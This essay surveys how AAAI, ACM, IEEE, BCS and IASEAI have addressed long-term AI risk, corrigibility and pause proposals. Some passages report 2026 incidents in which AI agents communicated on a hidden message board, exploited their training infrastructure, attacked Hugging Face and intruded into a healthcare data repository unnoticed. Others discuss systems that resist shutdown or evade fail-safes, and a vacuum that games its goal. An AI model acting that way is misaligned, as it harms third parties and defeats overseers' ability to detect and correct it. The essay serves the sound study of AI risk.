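| Validity | Did I build the right system? | Giving a robot vacuum cleaner the right goal | Teaching a powerful system what people value |
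| Security | Can someone manipulate it? | Closing flaws that hackers could exploit | Containing a system that might attack from inside |
| Control | If I built it wrong, can I fix it? | Handing a car back to its driver | Building a system that does not resist being switched off |

Verifying an AI system means proving a statement of the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". A verified system can still do harm if φ is false in the real world or if ψ was the wrong thing to require, which is a problem of validity. For example, a vacuum cleaner told to collect as much dirt as possible can meet that requirement by dumping its container and collecting the same dirt again and again, when the requirement should have been a clean floor. No proof can rule out such mistakes, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to check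 ψ against.

The long-term problems are harder versions of the near-term ones. Russell and colleagues noted that, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a formal system cannot prove in the obvious way that a similar system is reliable. A machine that redesigns itself would face this obstacle each time it tried to verify its successor. Control is difficult because a system choosing the best way to complete a task has a reason to avoid being switched off, which would stop it from finishing. It may also gather resources that would help with almost any task. Russell and colleagues wanted research on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist shutdown or changes to their goals.

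They argued that few researchers could confidently put the probability of superintelligence near zero, given how badly experts had predicted other technologies, but they did not claim it was coming soon. The physicist Ernest Rutherford, for example, dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. They wrote that a non-negligible risk was enough to justify a modest research budget, just as homeowners buy insurance without expecting a fire. They also quoted the 2009 panel's report and presented their paper as continuing such efforts.

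*AI Magazine* published the agenda as an ordinary article, which did not amount to an endorsement by AAAI. The open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), appeared under "Letters to the Editor". An editor's note reported nearly 7,000 signatories, including many AAAI Fellows, but did not mention any decision by AAAI.

The letter had strong support among AAAI's leaders. The first five people to sign included Dietterich, Horvitz and two future presidents, Selman and Rossi. But Hawking and Musk signed too. The letter asked only for research, so people who disagreed sharply about the danger could all sign it, and a signature is weak evidence of how likely someone thought a catastrophe was.

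### The 2023 letter and the pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Russell signed it, and Tegmark was a co-founder of the institute, so two of the three people behind the 2015 research agenda were now associated with a call for restrictions.

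The AAAI leaders' letter, *Working together on our future with AI*, followed in April, though the copy on AAAI's website gives no exact date. Its nineteen signatories wrote in a personal capacity. They were Rossi, the sitting president; Stephen Smith, the president-elect; and seventeen former presidents, including everyone who had held the office since 1999. At least five had served on the 2008–2009 panel. The signatories offered "a balanced perspective" and did not mention the pause letter. The table compares the two letters' main clauses.

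| Subject | Pause letter | AAAI leaders' letter |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Propaganda, lost jobs, minds that might replace people, loss of control of civilisation | Errors, bias, loss of privacy, misuse by "bad actors", effects on jobs |
| Current safety work | Laboratories are in an "out-of-control race" and are not planning adequately | Researchers are "hard at work" on the shortcomings |
| Training larger models | A public, verifiable pause of at least six months, which governments should impose if necessary | No limit; governments should give scientists the resources to study large models |
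| Companies | Joint safety protocols, audited by independent experts | Openness about technology and safety work; access to models for university researchers |
| Regulation | New authorities, tracking of large computing resources, certification, watermarking, liability for harm | Regulation of applications, good practice in risk assessment, action against criminal uses |
| Public research money | Technical AI safety | Large models, and AI's wider effects on society |
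| Researchers | Refocus on making existing systems safer, easier to interpret and better aligned | Expand work on safety, ethics, and short- and long-term effects, including at conferences |

Both groups expected great benefits from AI and wanted public funding and some regulation. The pause letter was also narrower than its critics sometimes assumed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), it did not call for a halt to all AI research or to the use of products already on the market.

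The main disagreement was over when governments should step in. The AAAI leaders wanted them to regulate applications of AI. This approach suits a biased hiring tool or an unreliable medical program, but it would help less against a system that becomes dangerous during training, before anyone uses it. The pause letter addressed that case by asking for limits on training and oversight of computing power. The AAAI leaders did not explain why they thought such limits unnecessary.

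Their letter also contains less about long-term risk than Dietterich and Horvitz's 2015 article, although AI had become much more capable by then. It does not mention superintelligence, loss of control or extinction, and refers only to AI's "longer-term effects". One likely reason is that nineteen people had to agree on the text. Selman also signed the pause letter, so at least one signatory was more worried than the AAAI letter suggests.

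### Too little concern, or too much?

Readers who feared superintelligence thought Dietterich and Horvitz had understated the danger. The person who started the LessWrong thread objected that their proposed safeguards did not yet exist. Dietterich and Horvitz wanted AI systems to detect when they had misunderstood a situation, which the systems were notoriously bad at doing. The poster also complained that the two had ignored how superintelligence would make control a different kind of problem, and suspected that they privately thought superintelligence would never arrive.

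Others in the thread defended them. One pointed out that the opening post had cut off a quotation halfway through a paragraph, and the poster agreed to add the missing text and change the title. Another, who noted that both men had signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, saw their article as an attempt to calm the public while asking for more safety funding.

The suspicion about their private beliefs was unfair to Dietterich, who had written that he could not rule out an intelligence explosion. The complaint about control was stronger. If a car misunderstands an instruction, its owner can stop it and correct the mistake, but a system more capable than its operators might prevent them from doing so. The Sorcerer's Apprentice comparison does not cover that possibility.

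Dietterich answered one version of this worry in his Edge essay, the suggestion that a devious machine might talk people into giving it more resources. He replied that this made great science fiction, but that limiting a new system's resources was easy in practice and that engineers did it every day when they tested devices. Those devices, however, were not trying to get around the limits. Russell and colleagues, whose draft Dietterich had commented on, took the problem more seriously and allowed that containing a very capable AI might prove "prohibitively difficult".

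Other researchers thought the fears deserved less attention. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, called the idea of superintelligent machines enslaving or destroying humanity "purely science fiction" (Polhemus, 2015, *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science*). Like Dietterich, he drew on computational complexity, but he reached a firmer conclusion. He welcomed open discussion but did not want fear to guide research. Someone who shares his view could object that publishing a research agenda in AAAI's magazine makes speculation look like established science.

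Critics had made a harsher form of this complaint against Russell and colleagues, calling their agenda "anti-AI". They rejected the label and replied that AI researchers have a duty to make sure the technology's effects are good. Their insurance argument is weaker than it looks, because insurers have long records of house fires and nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence. The argument can justify a modest budget, but it can't show how large the budget should be. A better defence of the agenda is that much of the work would be useful even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence, since engineers need to specify goals correctly and hand control back safely in ordinary cars and robots.

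## What ACM, IEEE, BCS and other societies have said

ACM, IEEE and BCS have written mostly about AI already in use and problems such as bias, privacy and weak accountability. Long-term risk appears in only a few of their texts. IEEE gave it a chapter in the 2016 and 2017 drafts of a guide to ethical design. ACM warned in 2023 that generative AI could cause "catastrophic harm", but did not discuss AI escaping human control. BCS took the firmest position, declaring the same year that AI was "not an existential threat to humanity".

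The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is newer than these societies and was founded specifically to deal with the risks and opportunities of rapid progress in AI.

### ACM's Code of Ethics and its principles for algorithms

ACM's Council adopted the current Code of Ethics in 2018. Guidance under one of its general principles covers machine learning, in which a system learns from experience and changes its behaviour without being reprogrammed. According to Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society*, ACM told members to take "extraordinary" care to find and reduce the risks of such systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its operators must reassess it often as it changes in use, "or it should not be deployed". ACM asked for similar monitoring of products that become part of essential activities such as travel,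 government and healthcare.

Read literally, this rule would apply to AI much more capable than today's, because nobody can reliably predict what such a system would do. But it takes effect only at deployment, so it would not cover a system that becomes dangerous during training. Reassessment also helps only if the operators can still withdraw the system, which they could not do after losing control of it. The Code binds individual ACM members but not the companies that employ them.

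ACM's policy committees first addressed algorithmic bias. In January 2017 the society's US Public Policy Council issued seven principles, which ACM's *Influential Computing Researchers and Practitioners Announce Steps to Prevent Algorithmic Bias* (2017) presented as a response to the spread of automated decisions. The council's *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017) gave education, credit, healthcare and employment as examples. Its principles cover awareness of bias, redress for people harmed by a decision, accountability, explanation, records of where data came from, auditing and testing. ACM's European council endorsed the statement, and the two councils re-released it together on 25 May, according to *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability*, a post by ACM's special interest group on AI (SIGAI).

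The US and European committees wrote a broader statement in 2022. It contains nine principles, one of which is to minimise harm. ACM (2022) also listed four recommendations:

- People who build or run a system should meet the standards that a human would have to meet when making the same decision.
- Developers should carry out extensive impact assessments before deployment.
- Lawmakers should require audit trails, which record how a system reached its results.
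- Operators should be responsible for their decisions whether or not they used an algorithm.

These remedies suit systems that make or recommend decisions about people. An audit trail lets an investigator reconstruct why a bank refused someone a loan, and the bank can then reverse the decision. An audit trail would come too late to remedy an irreversible catastrophe, although someone reading it beforehand might notice warning signs.

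### ACM's warning of "catastrophic harm"

ACM used much stronger language on 27 June 2023, seven months after the release of ChatGPT, when its Technology Policy Council published principles for generative AI. ACM SIGAI's *GenAI* (2023) reproduced them in part. The council wrote that these systems were becoming more powerful, evolving fast and spreading widely, and that they could cause "significant or even catastrophic harm". It added that existing ways of avoiding such harm "likely will not suffice". It called for great care at every stage, from research and design to deployment and use.

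The council did not define "catastrophic" or describe a catastrophe. It listed concerns about accuracy, disinformation, deception, privacy, security, bias, ownership and jobs. Several of these problems could do enormous damage if they affected a whole society at once, but none of them requires AI that people cannot stop. The warning therefore does not show whether the council believed in long-term risk.

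The thirteen principles are also milder than the warning. Nine restate or adapt those of 2022, and the four new ones concern limits on use, ownership of content, people's control over their personal data, and "correctability". ACM used "correctability" to mean that providers should give the public a place to report a system's errors, which is more modest than "corrigible", the word Russell and colleagues used for a system that does not resist shutdown. The principle on limits comes closest to dealing with loss of control, since it would forbid high-risk systems to operate without adequate safeguards, including a human in the loop.

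ACM also published a short briefing on generative AI that summer. It warned of "multiple large-scale risks to individuals, society, and the planet" and called for a rapid, internationally coordinated response. It urged governments to regulate AI products from design to deployment, to cover the whole supply chain, and to make controls proportionate to the risks. This goes beyond the regulation of applications that AAAI's presidents had requested in April, because rules about design apply before anyone uses a product. The two ACM texts are the strongest evidence that the society's policy bodies took very large harms seriously.

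Two years later, ACM's US committee was again focused on problems closer to those of 2017. AIhub's *Top AI ethics and policy issues of 2025 and what to expect* (2026) reports that the committee stressed explainability, the ability to say why a system produced a result. The committee considered this essential for fairness and argued that "black-box" systems, whose workings nobody can inspect, undermine science and democratic oversight. Explainability would also help people supervise a very capable system, but the committee's stated reason was fairness.

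A web search in December 2026 found no ACM policy statement devoted to AGI or superintelligence. The search may have missed one, since ACM has many committees, but the subject is not prominent in ACM's policy work.

### Why ACM and BCS prefer rules about use

In BigDATAwire's *Regs Needed for High-Risk AI, ACM Says* (2023), Jeanna Matthews, who helped write ACM's 2023 principles, distinguished between using ChatGPT to write a poem, or to polish text on a subject you know well enough to check, and using it where mistakes injure people. A single rule for the program would be too strict for writing poems or too lenient for use in a hospital, so Matthews and her co-authors wanted regulation of certain high-risk uses instead.

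BCS reached the same conclusion in 2023. It wrote that independent audits, trials under a regulator's supervision and close monitoring all depend on knowing the "intended use", which only the organisation deploying the system can supply. Some regulators also have long experience with particular uses. Medical devices, for example, already have to pass formal safety assessments, and BCS suggested that these assessments might be a reason healthcare had gone so far with AI.

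Rules about use can also draw on evidence of harm. In a BCS panel discussion, Adam Leon Smith, who chaired the society's Fellows Technical Advisory Group, cited the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which he said a change to an algorithm led to more than a thousand children going into foster care and brought down the government. After such a case, investigators can trace what went wrong, hold officials responsible and write a rule to prevent a repetition. Rules to prevent an AI catastrophe would have to rely on forecasts, about which experts disagree. Some people also say that talk of catastrophe diverts attention from victims like these children.

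Hadrien Pouget, a policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said on the same panel that best practice for a new technology develops by trial and error, and that the large-scale harms may not be known until later. He suggested that AI might need extra caution "beyond the application-specific focus".

An incident in July 2026 supports his point. *AI industry needs to 'professionalise', says deputy president of Britain's chartered institute* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that 1,200 OpenAI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, began communicating with one another, exploited loopholes in their training infrastructure, and built a secret message board in a shared repository. About 700 of them then worked together to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The incident began inside OpenAI's own systems, so limits on what customers may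 do with AI would not have prevented it.

A defender of use-based rules could reply that training is itself a use, and that a regulator could require a company to contain its experiments just as it requires a chemical plant to contain its reactions. That would work, but it would give the critics most of what they want, because regulators would then oversee how companies develop AI as well as how people use the finished product. The Dutch case gives no reason to avoid regulating both.

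### IEEE's chapter on AGI and superintelligence

IEEE addressed long-term AI risk years before ChatGPT. In December 2016, an initiative of its standards association on the ethics of autonomous systems released a draft guide, *Ethically Aligned Design*. One of the guide's eight chapters was "Safety and Beneficence of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Artificial Superintelligence (ASI)". That chapter took up seven of about eighty pages, compared with twelve for autonomous weapons and six for law. Digital Watch's *IEEE publishes a draft guide on ethics and artificial intelligence* noted that the public could comment until March 2017.

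In the chapter, the committee argued that unexpected behaviour becomes more dangerous as systems act more autonomously across more kinds of task. It also thought that safety would be hard to add to a very capable system late in its design. It wrote that future systems might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution had.

The committee recommended that research teams cultivate a "safety mindset" by looking in advance for ways their systems might go wrong. It wanted institutions to set up review boards for relevant projects, and researchers to share their safety work. It also wanted developers to accept that highly capable AI should benefit all of humanity rather than one state or organisation. The chapter's recommendations, like those in the research agenda in AAAI's magazine, were for preparation and did not include stopping anything. They went further in one respect, since a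 review board could object to a particular project.

The second draft kept the chapter under the same title, according to the list of issues in Explore AI Ethics (2017). The chapter's first issue was the danger of growing autonomy, reworded slightly to refer to how independently a system performs instead of how well it optimises complex objectives. IEEE again invited responses, and its *EADv2 Feedback* reproduces them unchanged except for the font and spacing.

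The first full edition followed in 2019. Tech Monitor described it as a 294-page report with eight general principles, produced by thousands of experts over three years. The edition appears to have no separate chapter on AGI or superintelligence. Its chapters cover topics such as classical ethics, well-being, personal data and "affective computing" (machines that recognise or imitate emotion). The opening chapter is called "From Principles to Practice", and this focus on practice may help explain the change. Engineers can follow instructions for handling personal data today, but nobody in 2019 could have written equivalent instructions for a superintelligence.

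IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* also has modest official standing. According to the guide, the initiative published it under its own auspices to further public understanding. The standards association endorsed the initiative's work, which is much weaker than adopting each recommendation. The chapter on superintelligence is therefore good evidence that an IEEE committee took the subject seriously in 2016 and 2017, but it does not show that IEEE's Board of Directors or its members did.

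The initiative had more lasting influence through a family of technical standards numbered from 7000. IEEE 7000 gives designers a process for finding and addressing ethical concerns while they develop a system. IEEE 7001 defines testable levels of transparency. IEEE 7009 covers fail-safe design, which aims to leave an autonomous machine in a safe state when something breaks.

None of these three standards sets requirements specific to AGI or superintelligence. The fail-safe standard comes nearest, because people need a dependable way to stop any autonomous system. But a fail-safe usually protects against a faulty part or an unexpected situation, and is much weaker against a capable system that works out how the fail-safe operates and avoids triggering it. The researchers studying shutdown had raised this possibility in 2015.

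### BCS's case against a pause

In spring 2023, BCS answered the Future of Life Institute's pause letter with a paper, *Helping AI grow up without pressing ‘pause’*. The society's Fellows Technical Advisory Group, a body of just over twenty senior members, wrote it with contributions from other BCS specialists, including members of its AI and information security groups. The paper presents its argument as the society's own.

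The main argument was that a pause would not work because some companies, criminal groups and entire countries would ignore it and gain an advantage over everyone who complied. Smith, one of the editors, later said the chief reason for opposing a pause had been the belief that no one would stop. This is a serious objection, and even someone who greatly fears AI could make it. It is weaker against the pause letter's proposal that governments step in if the laboratories refused. In 2023 only a few companies could train a model more powerful than GPT-4, so a pause did not require criminal groups to cooperate.

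BCS also warned that a pause would delay work on climate change, hunger and disease. But the paper wrongly said the Future of Life Institute had called for a pause on "all AI research and development". The institute had asked only for a halt to training the most powerful models, so most AI research on climate or medicine could have continued.

Third, BCS argued that it was "somewhat misleading" to suggest that AI would become too powerful within six months, or even six years. It called large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, a "distraction" from making AI reason better, and said they only appeared to reason well because people tend to see human qualities in machines. The six years run until 2029, but the reasoning behind the forecast has already failed. Language models have since become far better at reasoning, and by 2026 agents built on them could organise an attack on another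 company without anyone telling them to.

As an alternative to a six-month pause, BCS proposed audits, supervised trials, health warnings, informed consent and professional registration for the people who build AI. BCS acknowledged that AI had no independently accredited auditors or certification schemes, and that formal certification would have to wait another 12 to 18 months for international standards. It was therefore asking companies to keep developing more powerful models for at least a year before its main safeguard could begin.

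The paper also gave two different accounts of what safety required. It said that the missing guard rails were a matter of governance rather than technical innovation, but also that nobody could prevent chatbots from giving unsafe responses, such as advising a patient to commit suicide, without significant advances in the technology. If the second statement is right, auditors could report the problem but no company could fully fix it.

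### The BCS letter of June 2023

On 7 June 2023 BCS invited signatures for an open letter to counter what it called "AI doom" before the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety that autumn. Eight days earlier, leading AI researchers and company heads had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

The letter has only three sentences, and PC Gamer's *AI will be a 'transformative force for good' says expert-signed open letter* called it "more like a memo". The letter says that AI is not an existential threat and will bring great benefits if people make the right choices about how to develop and use it. It then asks Britain to lead in setting professional and technical standards, with a code of conduct, international collaboration and well-funded regulation, so that "Coded in Britain" becomes a mark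 of quality.

The opening sentence predicts benefits only if people make good decisions, but it denies an existential threat unconditionally, and these two claims do not fit together well. Many people who worry about extinction would accept the prediction, since they also think the outcome depends on what people decide. They would ask what happens if the decisions are bad, which the letter does not address. Unlike AAAI's 2009 panel, which called radical outcomes unlikely, BCS left no room for even a small probability of an existential threat.

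By 14 July the letter had 1,374 signatures, according to BCS's *The future of AI*, which names some of the signatories. They included Luciano Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo, philosophers at the Oxford Internet Institute; Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at Edinburgh; and Anne-Marie Imafidon, who runs Stemettes, an organisation that encourages girls into science and technology. BCS's chief executive, Rashik Parmar, also signed, as did its Council chair, Sharon Moore, and the chair of its specialist group on AI, Max Bramer. The BBC's *More than 1,300 experts call AI a force for good* noted that none of the signatories ran a major AI company.

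The number of signatures is weak evidence of opinion in the profession, because it equals only about 2% of BCS's membership, people outside BCS could sign, and those who disagree with an open letter have no way to register that on it. The support of so many office-holders does show that the letter reflected the view of BCS's leadership, and the society continued to describe that view as its own.

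The signatories also signed for different reasons. Richard Carter, who founded a cybersecurity company, told the BBC that an existential threat was "too far-fetched" because AI was nowhere near able to pose one. His argument was about AI in 2023, but long-term risk concerns later, more capable systems. Hema Purohit, who led BCS's work on digital health, signed partly because she wanted rules to ensure proper testing and governance, a reason that someone undecided about extinction could share.

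### Replies to BCS

*AI time to press the pause button*, by Penketh, summarised the BCS panel on the pause, which contained the most direct exchange of views. Pouget said he was "slightly in defence" of the pause letter, though not of the pause itself. He feared that people would grow comfortable with AI as it improved and hand over entire tasks to it. He thought oversight might decline if trust grew too quickly.

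When asked whether people could override an AI that went wrong, Parmar said that a person was always involved and could switch off the computer. He said "we're in good shape" as long as AI added to what people did and did not replace them.

His answer assumes that the person can switch the system off, which researchers who study shutdown do not take for granted, and that the person knows something is wrong. In September 2026 the Australian government revealed that OpenAI agents had broken into the country's repository of healthcare data. The intrusion took place in June, but OpenAI said it had not discovered it until August, as O'Sullivan reported. For about two months, nobody at OpenAI knew about the intrusion, so nobody there could have used an off switch in response.

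The Australian and Hugging Face incidents weaken the reassurance BCS offered in 2023 that human supervision would keep AI under control. They do not refute the claim that AI is not an existential threat, since neither came close to endangering humanity.

### BCS since the incidents of 2026

Emma Logan, BCS's deputy president, spoke about rogue agents at a technology conference in Edinburgh on 24 September 2026. She argued that AI had reached the point where society needed assurance, meaning independent checks that a system is safe and does what its supplier claims. BCS was leading a consortium for the British government to help build a profession to carry out such checks.

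Logan compared AI with medicine, law and engineering, where practitioners need qualifications and answer to a professional body. She said professionalism includes moments when people must challenge something "even if doing so is awkward". Similar requirements for AI could matter for long-term risk. An engineer who would lose a licence for approving an unsafe system has more reason to object than an ordinary employee, and a professional body could support the engineer against an employer.

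Logan's own account of the professions shows a weakness in the comparison. She said that their rules emerge because society learns, "sometimes painfully", what happens without them. Doctors and engineers improved their standards after patients died and bridges fell. People could learn in the same way from an incident like the one at Hugging Face, but not from a catastrophe that nobody survived or could reverse. A licence could provide assurance against such a catastrophe only if it were based on tests that predict failure in advance.

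In a survey of BCS members that Logan presented, 35% called AI the single biggest skills gap and seven in ten placed it among the top three. Four in five wanted recognised ethical training or certification. These answers show demand for the kind of professional standards BCS has promoted since 2023, but not what members think about extinction or loss of control.

Other BCS work in 2026 concerned the economy. In January the society responded to a British proposal for an "AI Growth Lab", where companies could test AI in real conditions under temporarily relaxed regulations. BCS (2026) said it answered "through a UK growth lens". It favoured public registers and reports on the tests, but not disclosures that would create security risks or help companies game the tests. In April, BCS's *Submission to the Business and Trade Committee Call for Evidence* (2026) dealt with AI, business and the workforce.

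BCS's tone has changed more than its policy. In 2023 Parmar dismissed "evil robot overlords", while in 2026 Logan cited agents that had escaped their limits as a reason for urgency. In both years, BCS's main remedy was competent professionals working to recognised standards.

### A society founded because of AI risk

IASEAI is an independent nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that AI systems operate safely and ethically and benefit all of humanity, according to Purdue University's *The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*. Unlike ACM and BCS, which serve people who share an occupation, it brings together academics, policy groups, civil society and industry around a shared concern with AI safety and ethics.

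Its first conference took place on 6 and 7 February 2025 at the Paris headquarters of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, according to ICT4Peace, a foundation that took part. Governments were about to meet in Paris for the AI Action Summit. Stuart Russell opened the conference by describing two possible futures, one with safe and ethical AI and another with no AI at all. "We are currently pursuing a third option," he said, according to Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference*. He compared humanity to passengers about to board an aeroplane that must stay in the air forever and has no safety standards.

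Logan would also make safety standards her theme, and aviation is a natural model for both her and Russell. Airlines can ground an aircraft after a fault, and investigators can study a crash. But Russell compared AI to an aeroplane that never lands, so the standards would be needed before take-off. The main difference between the IASEAI and BCS approaches is that BCS expected standards to develop alongside the technology, while Russell thought some had to come first.

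The speakers came from different sides of the debate, including Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has warned of extinction, and Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, who is better known for work on bias and other present harms. The association's name also combines safety and ethics. IASEAI's existence is therefore evidence that concerns about present harms and future catastrophe can share an organisation, though it does not settle which should receive more money or attention.

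The conference ended with a ten-point call to action for policymakers, researchers and industry. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, reported in *IASEAI '25* (2025) that many speakers thought AI was advancing faster than the government frameworks for managing it, and wanted immediate action before the risks became uncontrollable. None of the ACM or BCS texts emphasizes loss of control this much.

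The call had little visible effect on the summit that followed. The Global Governance Institute's *AI's Fast-Forward Button* said that industry lobbyists and governments pursuing national advantage were drowning out requests for safeguards on the most advanced models, on agents and on robots. The United States had just announced a policy of AI dominance.

IASEAI's urgency is weak evidence of what computer scientists in general believe, because people who consider the risks negligible have little reason to join. ACM's statements may instead understate members' concern, because a text acceptable to people with many different interests will tend to concentrate on harms that nobody disputes.

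On 16 September 2026, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, wrote to its president, Paul Nurse. They expressed "extreme concern" about the pace of AI development and its implications for humanity, and mathematicians among them urged the academy to declare an emergency. Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026) reported the next day that almost 200 researchers had signed. The Royal Society is not a computing society, and the letter is not its official position, but it shows members of a scientific body publicly asking their institution to take a stand.

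### The positions compared

The table covers the main texts above. The search behind it did not include two European associations, EurAI and CLAIRE, the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, or the China Computer Federation. It also did not include anything that IEEE or its American branch, IEEE-USA, issued in 2025 and 2026, or IASEAI's statements after February 2025. These organisations may have issued relevant statements that the table omits.

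| Society | Text | Date | Issuing body | Stance on long-term risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | Statement on algorithmic transparency | January 2017 | US Public Policy Council; the European council joined in May | Concerned with bias in automated decisions |
| ACM | Code of Ethics | 2018 | Council | No specific position; systems with unpredictable risks need frequent reassessment or should stay undeployed |
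| ACM | Principles for responsible algorithmic systems | October 2022 | US and European policy committees | Concerned with harm from decision-making systems |
| ACM | Principles for generative AI | June 2023 | Technology Policy Council | Warns of possible catastrophic harm; does not describe loss of control |
| IEEE | *Ethically Aligned Design*, two drafts | December 2016 and December 2017 | Initiative of the standards association | Treats AGI and superintelligence as a safety problem that needs early preparation |
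| IEEE | *Ethically Aligned Design*, first edition | 2019 | Same initiative | Appears to have no separate chapter on the subject |
| BCS | Paper against a pause | Spring 2023 | Fellows Technical Advisory Group | Doubts that AI will soon be too powerful; prefers audits and professional standards |
| BCS | Open letter | June 2023 | BCS, with 1,374 signatures by mid-July | Denies that AI is an existential threat |
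| BCS | Speech in Edinburgh | September 2026 | Deputy president | Cites rogue agents as a reason for independent assurance |
| IASEAI | Ten-point call to action | February 2025 | The association, at its first conference | Calls for action on AI safety ahead of the Paris summit |

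## The AAAI panel of 2025, which joined present and future risks

AAAI returned to long-term risk in March 2025, when it published the report of its second presidential panel on AI's future. Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University and Stuart Russell chaired the chapter on ethics and safety. They described harms that AI was already causing and presented an argument that people could lose control of AI more capable than themselves, an outcome the 2009 panel had thought unlikely. Other panelists were more concerned about exaggerated claims for AI, or doubted that existing methods would ever match human intelligence.

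### Rossi's panel and its chapters

Rossi, AAAI's president from 2022 to 2025, selected 24 researchers to work with her between summer 2024 and spring 2025. AAAI says they worked mostly online, with monthly calls for the whole panel and extra calls for each chapter team, and spent one full day together in January 2025. Rossi announced the report at AAAI's annual conference, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). Seven panelists had also served on the 2008–2009 panel.

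The earlier panel's terms of reference had explicitly included loss of control. Rossi gave her panel the broader task of describing where AI research was heading, and divided the report into 17 chapters on topics from computer hardware to geopolitics. Ethics and safety take up five of the report's more than 80 pages. In her introduction, Rossi hoped for AI that people could use safely when the stakes were high, but did not mention loss of control.

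The table lists seven chapters that bear on risk.

| Chapter | Chairs | Bearing on long-term risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI Ethics & Safety | Vincent Conitzer, Stuart Russell | The argument for loss of control, and its connection to present harms |
| AI Reasoning | Christian Bessiere, Holger Hoos, Subbarao Kambhampati | Whether anyone can guarantee that a system reasons correctly |
| Factuality & Trustworthiness | Henry Kautz | False statements and unreliable behaviour |
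| AI Agents | Virginia Dignum, Michael Wooldridge | Systems that act for people and deal with one another |
| AI Evaluation | Karen Myers | How much testing can establish |
| Embodied AI | Alan Mackworth | Machines that act in the physical world |
| AI Perception vs. Reality | Rodney Brooks | Exaggerated claims about what AI can do |

The chapter on AGI also matters here. Besides Bengio and Norvig, its outside contributors included Besmira Nushi of Microsoft Research.

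### Why AI researchers avoided speculation

Conitzer and Russell traced the division over long-term risk to AI's "winters", periods when support for the field collapsed after researchers had promised too much. Other computer scientists came to distrust AI. Before deep learning succeeded, many people who worked on machine learning avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence" and stressed the statistical rigour of their work. AI researchers learned not to speculate about the future, and philosophers such as Nick Bostrom did so instead.

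This history helps explain why the 2009 panel distrusted warnings from outside the field. But if researchers avoid a subject for fear of looking foolish, outsiders will write most of the work on it. So the fact that the warnings came mainly from outsiders was weaker evidence against them than it may have seemed in 2009.

The explanation has exceptions, since McAllester worked in AI and spoke openly about machines that improve themselves. It also leaves open whether the researchers' caution was a mistake. Brooks (2025), a roboticist at MIT, drew a different lesson from the same history in *AI Perception vs. Reality*. He wrote that hype bubbles always burst, because hype by definition goes beyond reality, and that funding then dries up. He wanted researchers to challenge inflated claims before that happened again.

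The two lessons are compatible. AI's winters give researchers good reason not to promise human-level AI within a few years, and to distrust confident predictions of when it will arrive, but much less reason to ignore what would happen if the field achieved it.

### How present and future harms connect

In AAAI's report, Conitzer and Russell called it misleading to assume, as people often do, that "AI ethics" researchers study immediate harms, such as discrimination, while "AI safety" researchers study human extinction. A self-driving car that might hit pedestrians is a safety problem today, and building AI with a significant chance of wiping out humanity would be morally wrong. A recommendation system that gradually draws its users into conspiracy theories raises both ethical and safety concerns.

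They also argued that more capable AI had worsened problems researchers had worried about for years. Romance scammers could now change their faces during live video calls. Autonomous weapons had "arrived in force". Researchers had shown that software designed to avoid toxic molecules would generate highly toxic ones if someone reversed a single sign. A man who bombed a Tesla Cybertruck had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack.

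Alignment had changed from a speculative subject into everyday engineering. Developers could guide a chatbot with an English sentence, such as an instruction to prefer the answer that sounded most like Martin Luther King Jr. or Mahatma Gandhi. Conitzer and Russell thought that most AI researchers would have laughed at this five years earlier. They considered such methods "extremely brittle" and doubted whether any of them was the right approach. If companies use the same methods on much stronger systems, a weakness that makes a chatbot rude today could have far worse effects.

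Their main conclusion was that "we currently lack technical and regulatory mechanisms" to deal with these risks. The open questions they listed show what they thought was missing:

- Should developers check a system when it is ready for release, build safety into its design, or monitor it throughout its use?
- Who is responsible when different groups supply the parts of a system?
- What early signs would show that AI was escaping human control?
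- Should ethics boards review AI research, including the practice of training models on the whole web?

The 2009 panel recommended research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems. Sixteen years later, Conitzer and Russell asked whether formal verification might be "hopeless in the age of neural networks". A neural network's behaviour depends on a huge collection of numbers set by training, and nobody can read those numbers the way they can read the rules programmers write for ordinary software.

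Bessiere, Hoos and Kambhampati were more hopeful. They pointed out that formal methods could already check whether small changes to an input would fool a neural network, and they expected combining formal reasoning with machine learning to help with AI safety. But each check covers one property of the network near one input, which is far from proving that an agent will behave well for a week on the open internet.

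The statement about regulation is too strong if it means that no mechanisms existed. Myers listed several in her chapter, including a risk-management framework from NIST, the American standards agency, and an international standard for managing AI systems. Conitzer and Russell themselves mentioned safety institutes and attempts at regulation. Their point is more convincing if it means that these measures were inadequate, since a framework can require a company to assess a risk that nobody yet knows how to measure.

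Risks with the same causes may also need different remedies. Better monitoring and clearer responsibility would help against both fraud and loss of control, but a law against deepfake pornography would do nothing about a system that resists shutdown. The chapter makes a good case for studying present and future risks together, but a weaker one for treating them as a single problem.

### The argument for loss of control

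Conitzer and Russell stated the argument in a few sentences and quoted Alan Turing's remark of 1951 that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". They began from the assumption that AI becomes more capable than people across the board. The argument then has four steps:

1. People find it hard to specify objectives correctly.
2. AI systems are therefore very likely to pursue objectives that conflict with what people want.
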